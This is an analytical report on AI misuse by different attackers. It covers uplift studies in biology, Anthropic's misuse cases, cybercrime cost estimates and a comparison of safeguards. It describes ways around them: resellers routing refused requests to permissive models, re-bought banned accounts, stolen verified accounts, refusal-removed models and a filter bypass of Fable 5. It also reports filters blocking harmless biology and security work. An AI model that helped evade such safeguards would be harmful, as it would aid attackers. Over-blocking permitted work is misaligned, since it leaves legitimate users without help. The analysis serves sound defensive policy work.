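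Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that novices without it had, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, the experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%.

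The studies' results probably differ mainly because the participants had different tasks. In a written test, an expert has already stated the problem precisely, and a novice can give it to a model and copy out the answer. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the model's advice and carry it out by hand.

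One result from the computer-based study fits this explanation. In a long virology task, participants scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect AI gave no advantage because it usually helps people find the right information, which everyone already had. An error in the instructions makes this task less reliable than the others.

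The two studies are compatible, because AI can greatly improve a novice's answers while only slightly improving the novice's results in the lab. By mid-2025, it had made the knowledge steps in the chain much easier and the practical steps a little easier. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so neither gives an upper limit on the help available today.

Neither study tested will, because the participants were volunteers and nobody asked them to harm anyone. The laboratory trial gives limited evidence about persistence, since 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions despite hourly pay and the promise of a bonus. A real attacker would have a stronger reason to continue, but would not be paid and might see no sign of progress for months.

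The trial also did little to test whether novices could work in secret. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, so participants worked without human help, as a loner might. But they supplied an equipped laboratory, the materials and safety training. A real attacker would have to get these without attracting attention, and then combine tasks that the trial kept separate. The trial may therefore overstate what novices could achieve in the real world, though it may understate the value of newer models.

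### What developers now conclude about their models

Developers have become less sure that their models are safe in this respect. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Safeguards then were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company can't give the same assurance about today's models, and has released the most capable ones, such as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block a much wider range of biological questions.

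Zhang reports that by February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold.

Anthropic's most recent judgements are more definite, though they concern skill rather than will. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November, the company judged that its strongest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

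### Who misused Claude for biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report is unusual in describing how real people used a model for worrying biological work. The people in its five cases were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. None of the cases involved a novice or a terrorist, and the company does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

- In the first case, researchers sought funding to study how a mosquito-borne virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Claude refused to help with the application.
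- In the second, a scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the scientist to weak ones, and Anthropic thinks they provided mainly clerical help.
- In the third, somebody used Claude Opus 5 to write a whole grant application on pox viruses in about an hour, for a laboratory associated with a state.
- The last two cases involved state-supported research on venoms and toxins. Both projects had largely medical aims, but the results could also be used to harm people. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports.

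These people appeared to want funding, data analysis, publishable results and reliable access to a good model. Some of their institutions may have had other aims, and the Soviet example shows that scientists can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

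The cases support Hersman and Nelson's complaint that states get too little attention, but they don't show that lone attackers are absent. Anthropic chose notable examples, and its investigators may more easily detect an institution that sends thousands of messages through suspicious accounts than a loner who asks a few questions and gives up. A loner could also avoid Anthropic's notice by using a downloaded model.

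The users in these cases were already skilled, and AI saved them time, as it did for the state hackers described earlier. A filter designed to keep beginners away from known weapons let through much of the work on toxins, as Anthropic had intended.

### Does a profit motive carry over to biology?

Profit explains much of cybercrime, but extortion with a contagious disease would be a poor way to make money, even if AI made biological weapons easier to produce. A ransomware gang can restore the files of a victim who pays and do that victim no further harm. Criminals who released a contagious disease could not end the epidemic in exchange for payment, and the disease might reach their own families.

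The likely punishment would also be far greater. Suppose an extortionist threatens to release a germ and demands $10 million, with a 5% chance of getting it. The expected income is $500,000. If the chance of arrest is 50%, and the extortionist would pay $5 million to avoid prison, as the ransomware crew in the earlier example would, the expected punishment equals a loss of $2.5 million. At those odds, the ransom would have to exceed $50 million for the threat to be worth making, even if the weapon cost nothing.

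Someone who still wanted to try would be better off bluffing, because a hoax needs no laboratory. Threats and hoaxes make up most of the cases that Carus confirmed. A profit-driven criminal might therefore use AI to make a threat more convincing instead of learning to grow a virus.

Profit matters more for people who supply others. In Anthropic's biological cases, only the resellers who provided covert access to Claude had a clear commercial motive. One platform served dozens of life scientists. Its developers treated Claude's refusals as a problem for their customers and routed sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

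The resellers resemble access brokers. They make money from every subscription, so they don't need to want an epidemic or even know what their customers are doing. A customer who wanted to cause mass death would get part of the skill from the model that the reseller gave them access to.

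## Comparing frequent crime with rare catastrophe

Online fraud and extortion harm people every day, but no one is known to have caused a catastrophe with an AI model's help. People who work on AI misuse disagree about whether preventing these frequent crimes or preventing a catastrophe deserves more effort.

Some would focus on the harm that is already happening. Criminals take billions of dollars a year through scam messages and phone calls, and some already use AI to do it. People working on fraud can check whether losses fall, and change course if they don't. The chance of a catastrophe is mostly a matter of judgement, so a frightening enough scenario could justify almost any budget.

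Others reply that one disaster could do more damage than decades of ordinary crime. Even an unlikely event can account for most of the expected harm, and the lack of a successful attacker so far is weak evidence that there will never be one. Banks lose money to fraud, so they have reason to fight it, but few businesses would profit from preventing an epidemic. A country can also recover from a bad year of fraud and learn from it, which may not be true of a severe epidemic.

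### What cybercrime costs

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), estimates that hacking and online fraud cost the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own from three parts.

| Part | Main evidence | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' losses | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults | $200 billion |
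| Organisations' losses and repair costs | A 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | $200 billion |
| Spending on protection | Market research on the security industry | $100 billion |

The figure for organisations depends heavily on judgement. In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and about 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost these businesses £8,260 on average. Averaged over all businesses, that is about $726 each.

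Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by three to allow for other incidents in the same year, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to get from the British economy to the world's. The result is roughly $180 billion, which they round up.

The factor of three is a guess. Businesses that noticed attacks had about twenty a year on average, so the factor could be as low as one (if only the worst attack cost money) or as high as twenty (if all cost the same). That range alone could put the estimate anywhere from $60 billion to $1.2 trillion. Fewer than 80 large companies supplied cost data, so a single very expensive case could also change the average a lot.

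The figure for individuals is also uncertain because the American survey behind it, which found an average loss of $49 per adult, covered only six kinds of crime. Those six made up about 30% of the relevant complaints to the FBI in 2019 but only 14% in 2024, after investment scams and some other crimes had grown. The report lists the 14% figure but divides by 30%, which gives about $208 billion. Dividing by 14% would give about $445 billion and raise the overall total to roughly $750 billion, still within the stated range.

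Official figures are much lower because they include only what victims report. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records losses of $20.9 billion, 85% of it from fraud. Investment scams alone accounted for $8.6 billion. In Britain, romance scams cost victims £106 million a year, according to police figures cited by Mai and colleagues.

The FBI's total is a misleading basis for comparing the damage from ransomware and fraud. It includes just $32.3 million for ransomware and more than 500 times as much for fraud, but the ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business and repairs. Some victims also report no amount, and others go directly to an FBI field office, which keeps them out of the count. The ransoms that investigators traced worldwide that year came to about 25 times the FBI's ransomware figure.

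The FBI also labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share may be higher. But some of those scams would have worked without it, so we can't treat the $893 million as harm that AI added.

### Why the estimates vary so widely

Much of the variation comes from guesses about unreported crime. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre thought only 10% to 12% of American victims reported to the centre in 2016. If losses in each country are proportional to the size of its economy, the FBI's total for 2024 implies worldwide losses of $630 billion if people report 10% of losses, or $70 billion if they report 90%.

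The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). Its figures for all online crime, cryptocurrency fraud and AI-enabled fraud are each about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied the same correction to every category. That probably overstates losses from the largest crimes, since someone who loses their life savings is more likely to contact the FBI than someone who loses $50.

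Estimates of the size of cybercrime also depend on what they count. One estimate from 2018 put it at $1.5 trillion, but the forum discussion *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* points out that $800 billion of that came from illegal online markets. A drug sale on one of these markets is a crime, but the buyer hasn't lost money to a hacker or fraudster.

The highest estimates often measure what attackers could destroy. In 2018 RAND published three models with totals from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Two of them added up the value exposed to cyberattacks without accounting for how likely an attack was, and one of those counted every asset, including cornfields. The third used about 900 incidents serious enough to be recorded in a commercial database and assumed that other companies would lose the same share of their revenue. Lukosiute and colleagues note that $22.5 trillion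 is about 22% of the world's economic output and that RAND's researchers weren't trying to measure actual losses.

Security companies can also gain publicity from large figures, but the true cost isn't necessarily low. Thomas, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that widely accepted estimates may be far too small.

Estimates of the total cost of cybercrime are too uncertain to show a moderate effect of AI. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 20% rise would add $100 billion, an amount some developers have treated as catastrophic. A rise of only 0.2% would add $1 billion, the damage threshold in SB 53, a California AI safety law. Lukosiute and colleagues see a possible "blind spot" here, because safety frameworks typically focus on one large event rather than many small ones.

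Reported losses also rise quickly without AI. The FBI's total grew by 49% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year, and by 21% in 2023.

### Did crime jump when ChatGPT appeared?

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for an effect in two sets of more frequent data: 464 million reports of IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) that people had linked to malicious activity, and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. Both sets ran until October 2023, and Luu and Samuel used ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the dividing line.

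They fitted this equation to the weekly counts:

reports = starting level + earlier trend + jump at release + change in trend after release

Weekly reports of malicious addresses jumped by 1.12 million, about a quarter above the earlier trend. Weekly scam reports jumped by about 722, or roughly three quarters. Neither jump is likely to be random noise, and the jump in scam reports remained after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin.

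But the study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused either jump. It has no comparison series, such as reports of a crime that a chatbot couldn't help with, so anything else that changed at about the same time could be responsible. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, which may have created new openings for scammers and made people more alert to fraud. The websites that collect the reports may also have gained users.

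The timing is also odd. Criminals needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, so we would expect a gradual rise that continued as models improved, but reports of malicious addresses jumped at once and then levelled off. Luu and Samuel advise caution about cause and effect. They also measured reports, not losses, so even if the effect were proven, we wouldn't know how much money AI had helped criminals steal.

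### Modelling attackers, attempts and damage

Another approach is to estimate the harm from each kind of attack separately. Murray and colleagues did this for nine scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. They range from amateurs who send deceptive emails to elite state hackers who spy on governments. In each one:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

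The researchers first estimated these numbers for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, using police data, security companies' reports and past cases. They estimated the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps that must all succeed. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the changes for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude play five different experts. A simulation then combined the answers, including the uncertainty in each.

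The researchers don't give motive its own number in these models because they infer it from the attacker and the method. Motive still affects most of the inputs. The number of attackers depends on how many people want to carry out a given attack and prefer it to the alternatives. Fear of arrest can limit how often they try, and what they hope to gain helps determine whom they attack and therefore how much damage they do.

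As an example with invented figures, suppose 200 criminals each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. In the table, only the people involved change.

| Change | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million |
| Half of the 200 switch to a fraud that pays better | $25 million |
| 1,800 newcomers join, as active and capable as the rest | $500 million |
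| 1,800 newcomers join, but each tries three times and succeeds 1% of the time | $77 million |

Ten times as many attackers can mean ten times the harm or only about 50% more, depending on who the new attackers are. Small changes can also compound. If AI raised all four inputs by half, the harm would be about five times as large. But raising one input may lower another, as when a ransomware gang breaks into more companies than its negotiators can handle.

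In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased the expected harm. No single input drove the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because more attempts attract more police attention. The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. Murray and colleagues suspect this was partly due to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty.

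They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In the one scenario where they could compare human experts with simulated ones, the humans predicted a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. So the experts were least sure of the inputs that depend most on what attackers want, and testing a model's hacking ability wouldn't help them much in estimating those.

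### A break-even calculation

To compare a safeguard against fraud with one against a catastrophe, we can use:

harm averted per year = yearly probability × damage × share of the harm the safeguard prevents

Individuals' fraud losses are certain to occur, so their probability is 1. A programme that prevents 0.1% of these $200 billion losses would save $200 million a year.

Now take a programme that would prevent 20% of the expected harm from a deliberate epidemic that kills 10,000 people. If we value each life at $10 million, which is close to what American government agencies use, the damage is $100 billion. The two programmes avert equal harm when:

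probability = $200 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.2) = 1% a year

| Yearly chance of the epidemic | Fraud programme averts | Epidemic programme averts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $2 billion |

Righetti's estimate for a future with AI help was also about 1%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to nearly 13%. One could therefore reasonably believe that the fraud programme is several times better, or that the epidemic programme is more than ten times better. The historical record doesn't help much in choosing between these views, because it contains about one biological attack a year and most were tiny.

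The result is just as sensitive to the assumed damage. Righetti's category starts at ten thousand deaths. If such epidemics killed a million people on average, the damage would be $10 trillion and the break-even probability would fall to 0.01% a year. This is the main reason people who worry about catastrophes aren't persuaded by a long record of small attacks.

But a higher estimate of damage should come with a lower estimate of probability, because larger disasters are usually harder to cause. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week to be catastrophic. That is roughly ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. An estimate of how often hackers cause small blackouts would be far too high for a blackout of that size.

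The assumed share of harm prevented deserves as much scrutiny. If most would-be attackers could switch to a downloadable model, a developer's filter might prevent 2% of the harm instead of 20%, and the break-even probability would rise to 10%. For fraud, also, if only 4% of losses involve AI, as the FBI's labels suggest, a safeguard on AI models would have to stop about 2.5% of AI-related fraud to prevent 0.1% of all fraud.

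The $200 billion leaves out harm that is hard to express in dollars, including victims' distress and the suffering of trafficked people whom criminal groups in Southeast Asia force to run scams. Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the disaster, and others would give less weight to a probability that nobody can check.

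### What the next $10 million would achieve

Where to spend more depends on how much harm the next unit of effort would avert, which usually falls as the easiest work gets done. So even if we knew the total harm from fraud and from epidemics, we wouldn't know where to spend more. The table gives an invented example.

| Spending | Extra harm averted, fraud | Extra harm averted, epidemics |
|---|---|---|
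| First $10 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| Second $10 million | $90 million | $70 million |
| Third $10 million | $40 million | $30 million |

The best way to divide $30 million is to spend $20 million against fraud and $10 million against epidemics, which averts $410 million of harm. Spending it all against fraud would avert $330 million. If banks had already paid for the first two steps against fraud, the next $10 million should go to epidemics, even though fraud might still be the larger problem.

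So the $500 billion estimate doesn't show that AI developers should move staff from biology to fraud. The world already spends about $100 billion a year on protection against cybercrime, and another $10 million might add little, though it might achieve a lot if spent on something only a developer can do, such as finding scammers among its own users. Similarly, the possible size of an epidemic doesn't justify a fifth biological test if the first four have settled whether a model needs safeguards.

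The two kinds of work also need different people. A virologist who stops designing tests can't simply take over a fraud investigation, so moving effort between them takes time and resources.

### Is fraud neglected?

Government researchers, at least, are paying attention to fraud. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a programme on criminal misuse that works with national security and serious crime specialists. Its staff try to identify where in a crime AI would help most, and they test models for that kind of help. They also study anonymised records of how people use models, have experts play the part of criminals, and look for policies that might reduce the risk. The institute was still recruiting a leader, a scientist and an engineer for this work, so the programme may have been quite small.

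In the institute's fraud test, Mai and colleagues graded 20,088 answers and found that 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use in a crime. In 67.5% of cases, the model refused or gave nothing better than what experts thought a web search would provide.

About 5.6% of the answers were ready to use or better, which may be enough for a fraudster who can keep asking. The share was 22.5% for two models that other people had modified to remove their refusals. Giving an innocent reason for a request also made the answers more useful, while simple jailbreaks made almost no difference.

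These results don't show that AI is of little use to fraudsters. The low scores reflect both refusals and a lack of ability, and refusals seem to have mattered more. The most usable answers came from a modified version of a small Llama model that anyone can download, and larger or newer models didn't consistently score higher. The test had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, and it included no serious attempt to get past the safeguards. The newest models tested date from 2025.

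It also covered only text. An AI model that talks to a hundred victims at once in a cloned voice could increase a romance scammer's income even if the scammer learns nothing new from it. The institute was recruiting people to test audio, video and AI agents, and we would probably learn more about AI's effect on fraud from those tests than from another set of written questions.

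## Which safeguards fit which attackers

A safeguard that stops one kind of attacker may hardly affect another. A developer has five main ways to keep attackers from misusing a model. It can filter requests, watch accounts and ban some of them, check who its users are, give its strongest models only to chosen organisations, or keep the model's weights (the file of numbers that lets anyone run it) private. Governments, banks and other companies can also step in later, for example by stopping a ransom payment or a DNA order.

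### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add filters, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block risky requests or answers. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic set its hacking filters to block criminal work, such as writing ransomware, and work that security professionals also do, such as breaking into a network to test it. As a "safety margin", the filters also block many harmless requests because they look slightly suspicious.

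Filters delay newcomers the most. Hughes and colleagues consider complaints on criminal forums compelling evidence of this, although many forum users said that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American ones. Experienced gangs can do the blocked steps themselves, and state hackers have time to find a way around the filters. Filters are more likely to stop lone attackers who need months of help with biology, because Righetti estimates that most of them would give up within months anyway.

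Fraudsters are probably the attackers least affected by Fable 5's hacking filters, which don't cover scams that involve no malware or other hacking. Separate filters cover some of the topics those filters leave out, but a romance scammer's request for a friendly message looks like anyone else's.

Filters wrongly block many requests from legitimate users because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 100 in a million security questions are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 2% of the rest. It would stop 95 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones.

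More than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The interruptions mostly affected a few professions, though. SC Media quotes a security researcher at IBM who complained that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks like reading a blog post. At launch the filters also blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these interruptions by about 85%, but professional biologists still couldn't use the model for research in areas such as virology and toxicology.

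### Monitoring and bans

A developer can look for patterns that no single request reveals. Guru and colleagues say that after studying the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic expanded its detection to cover the techniques its riskiest users had in common and began looking for signs of attacks that an AI agent runs by itself.

A ban does little to hinder a criminal who can buy another account cheaply. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts, and forum users asking for help to get around bans. The reseller that supplied life scientists with Claude was back within days of losing its accounts. Bans therefore delay organised criminals only briefly, though they may deter newcomers who are just experimenting.

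Monitoring can still be worth the effort when bans fail, because the developer can warn victims, as Anthropic did in the suspected Chinese campaign. These warnings matter most against state proxies, who lose more from discovery than from a closed account. Monitoring works poorly against a lone attacker who asks a few questions and stops.

Legitimate users give up some privacy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone who uses a Mythos model must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days. If a criminal steals a customer's account, the customer may also lose access or owe money for the attack.

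### Identity checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the hacking filters for security professionals who prove who they are. It has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins to test defences | Two weeks, currently longer |
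| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals need a government ID and may have to take a live photo of themselves. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access generally has to show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent client work. Anthropic bans extortion in every tier.

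Few newcomers could meet the requirements for Red Team Access. A loner could apply for Defense Access but would have to give a real name before doing anything illegal, which should deter anyone who fears arrest.

Organised criminals can get around the checks by stealing the account of someone who has already passed them. Anthropic tries to limit this by making organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. A stolen key should then be useful for days instead of months.

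Identity checks are weakest against attackers who have genuine credentials. In 2025 American prosecutors brought charges alleging that employees of firms that help ransomware victims had carried out BlackCat attacks themselves. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had better credentials than most biologists. The contractor i-Soon was a real company with security staff, so a similar firm set up as a front in another country might look convincing on paper.

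Honest applicants mostly face paperwork and waiting. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton describes how Claude blocked his work and Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. But independent researchers can't get the higher tiers of access, however skilled they are.

### Restricted release

Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that these partners soon found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities. The same month, it released Fable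 5 to the public with unusually broad filters. Fable and Mythos are now the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations get the less restricted version.

Restricted release delays attackers who need the newest abilities, including state proxies, until a less careful developer releases an equally capable model. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed to get it. Restricted release does nothing to stop a fraudster who only needs last year's model.

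Restricting access to a model mainly harms the defenders who are left out, such as a small hospital with no security team. Anthropic's partial answer is to give them finished results. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that giving people only a fix for a flaw or a security alert is much less risky than letting them use the model directly.

### Withholding model weights

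Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't monitor or ban them, or take the model back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, as Zhang points out. Withholding the weights lets the developer keep using the other four safeguards.

How much this achieves depends on what attackers can download instead. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that downloadable models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. The gap has been smaller in some areas. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on practical biological knowledge. Models already downloadable from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b might not have denied attackers much.

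Newcomers on the forums found downloaded models slow and disappointing, at least until the end of 2025. A gang or a state proxy can afford better computers and the staff to adapt a model. For a lone ideologue, the greatest advantage of a downloaded model may be secrecy, because nobody at an AI company sees the questions.

Even so, developers that publish weights seldom describe the attackers they have in mind. Withholding weights has drawbacks too, because outside researchers can't study the model freely and companies with confidential data can't run it on their own machines.

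### The five safeguards compared

The entries below are judgements based on the cases described so far, because a developer can count the requests it blocks but not the attacks its safeguards prevent.

| Safeguard | Newcomer | Organised criminal | State proxy | Lone ideologue | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Strong delay | Some delay to hacking, little to fraud | Little delay | Useful delay, especially in biology | Blocked work in biology and security |
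| Monitoring and bans | Deters some | Brief delay | Brief delay, but risk of exposure | Weak if requests are few | Less privacy, mistaken bans |
| Identity checks | Stops most | Some delay; stolen accounts still work for a while | Some delay; front companies may pass | Deters most, but not insiders | Paperwork, waiting, exclusion of individuals |
| Restricted release | Strong delay | Strong delay to advanced hacking, none to fraud | Delay, unless the state steals or builds a similar model | Strong delay | Many defenders go without |
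| Withholding weights | Keeps filters and bans in force | The same | Little effect if the state has its own model | Keeps questions visible to the developer | Less research and independence |

The safeguards hinder newcomers most, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that experienced criminals gained more from AI. Fraud is the largest gap, because none of the five safeguards does much to stop a scammer who needs only ordinary help with writing.

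### Limits on ransom payments

Measures outside the model can target an attacker's bottleneck whether or not the attacker uses AI. For ransomware gangs, that bottleneck is usually getting victims to pay.

The UK government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will go into the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days.

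The UK's ransomware plan is weaker than earlier versions. According to Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, the government had wanted every victim to report attacks. It had also promised to develop a system in which victims not covered by the ban would tell officials before paying, so that officials could block illegal payments. The new announcement includes neither measure.

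Critics doubt that the ban will change whom criminals attack, since many gangs take whatever victims they can get. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators the ban covers, so an attacker may not know who is barred from paying.

The invented ransomware crew from earlier kept $1.2 million in three months. Suppose the ban covers a tenth of its victims, who would otherwise have paid as often and as much as the rest. If the crew can't tell which victims are covered, it loses about $120,000, but hospitals are no safer than before. If it can tell, it attacks other companies instead of hospitals, so its income hardly changes. A partial ban can protect the organisations it covers or reduce criminals' income, but it's hard to do both fully.

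Experience elsewhere doesn't settle whether banning ransom payments reduces attacks. North Carolina already bars its public bodies from paying, and a state official told The Record that this discourages attackers, but specialists quoted by Government Technology argued that such laws won't reduce attacks. The worldwide trend gives the sceptics some support, at least in the short run. A smaller share of victims paid in 2025 even without a general ban, and gangs responded by claiming more victims.

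Gangs may also find other ways to earn. RUSI argues that cybercriminals innovate mainly when a source of income closes. It describes Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March 2026 to sell data stolen in ransomware attacks. Britain's reporting rule could be as useful as the ban, because it would give the government better figures on whether attacks and payments fell.

Payment rules don't affect attackers who don't want a ransom. A hacktivist or a spy would carry on as before.

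### Gangs, money laundering and patching

Police action has had the clearest measured effect on a single gang. According to Murray and colleagues' figures, the average payout to LockBit's affiliates fell by about five sixths between 2024 and 2025, after the British-led operation against the gang. Its effect on ransomware as a whole is harder to judge. Ransom payments rose from $220 million in 2019 to more than $1 billion in 2023, according to *Showing the Receipts*, and then fell in 2024. The LockBit operation may have contributed, but BlackCat also shut down that year and more victims refused to pay. By late 2026 there were more gangs than ever, many of them small.

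Sanctions can reach people the police can't arrest, by making it illegal to pay them. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024. Enforcement has lagged, though, and Martin notes that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

Action against money laundering affects both ransomware gangs and North Korean thieves, since they have to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. It does little to stop hackers whose government pays them a salary. Its effects can also be short-lived. In March 2025 American and European authorities shut down Garantex, a Russian exchange popular with criminals, and its operators moved customers to a new exchange called Grinex.

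Faster patching (installing repairs for software flaws) helps against almost any hacker. In Sophos's and Beazley's latest figures, 18% to 28% of ransomware attacks began with an exploited flaw. Perfect patching would have prevented those attacks at most, and fewer if the criminals had switched to stolen passwords. AI could change that limit by helping both defenders and attackers find flaws faster. But the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found remain dangerous until somebody writes the repairs and users install them.

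### Bank controls and DNA orders

Banks can stop a scam payment even after the victim has believed the message, so their controls are useful however well an AI model wrote it. British banks check whether the name on a payment matches the account, and since October 2024 they have usually had to refund customers tricked into sending money. Losses from such scams fell from about £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Most of the fall came before the refund rule, and losses rose again in early 2025, so it's unclear how much any one control achieved. Scammers can also ask for cryptocurrency, which may avoid some of these checks.

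For biology, the nearest equivalent is screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This could stop a loner who has learned from an AI model what to do but can't make the DNA. It would hardly affect a state laboratory that makes its own. It also wouldn't have stopped most of the lone poisoners in Binder's data, who used chemicals or toxins.

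Screening orders works only if nearly every supplier does it well. In a test MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that good screening should have stopped. Screening would probably delay honest laboratories and require them to answer some extra questions, which seems a small burden compared with blocking most of virology in an AI model.

### Mismatches that change a decision

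Measuring only what novices gain is the mismatch most likely to mislead a developer. A model that makes beginners no more successful might still let a skilled criminal attack five times as many companies. To detect this, developers would have to recruit experienced participants and measure how much time the model saves them. Anthropic has moved in this direction with a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, whose criteria include whether a jailbreak speeds up experts or helps only novices.

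Many cyber tests also stop at the break-in, although ransomware gangs struggle more with what comes afterwards. RUSI cites a GuidePoint report that a gang called FulcrumSec used a language model to search stolen data for leverage while negotiating with the victim. A developer could test for this by giving people a large set of invented company files and timing how long they take to find the most damaging ones, with and without AI. Filtering out such searches would be a poor remedy, because lawyers and auditors search files in the same way. Monitoring could work better if it linked the search to signs of a theft. RUSI sees only limited evidence that gangs use AI like this, so developers should probably run the test before building any expensive safeguard.

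Overlooking what attackers already have can also harm legitimate users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. The US government then barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws. The bypass had therefore given attackers little or no extra help, but legitimate users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

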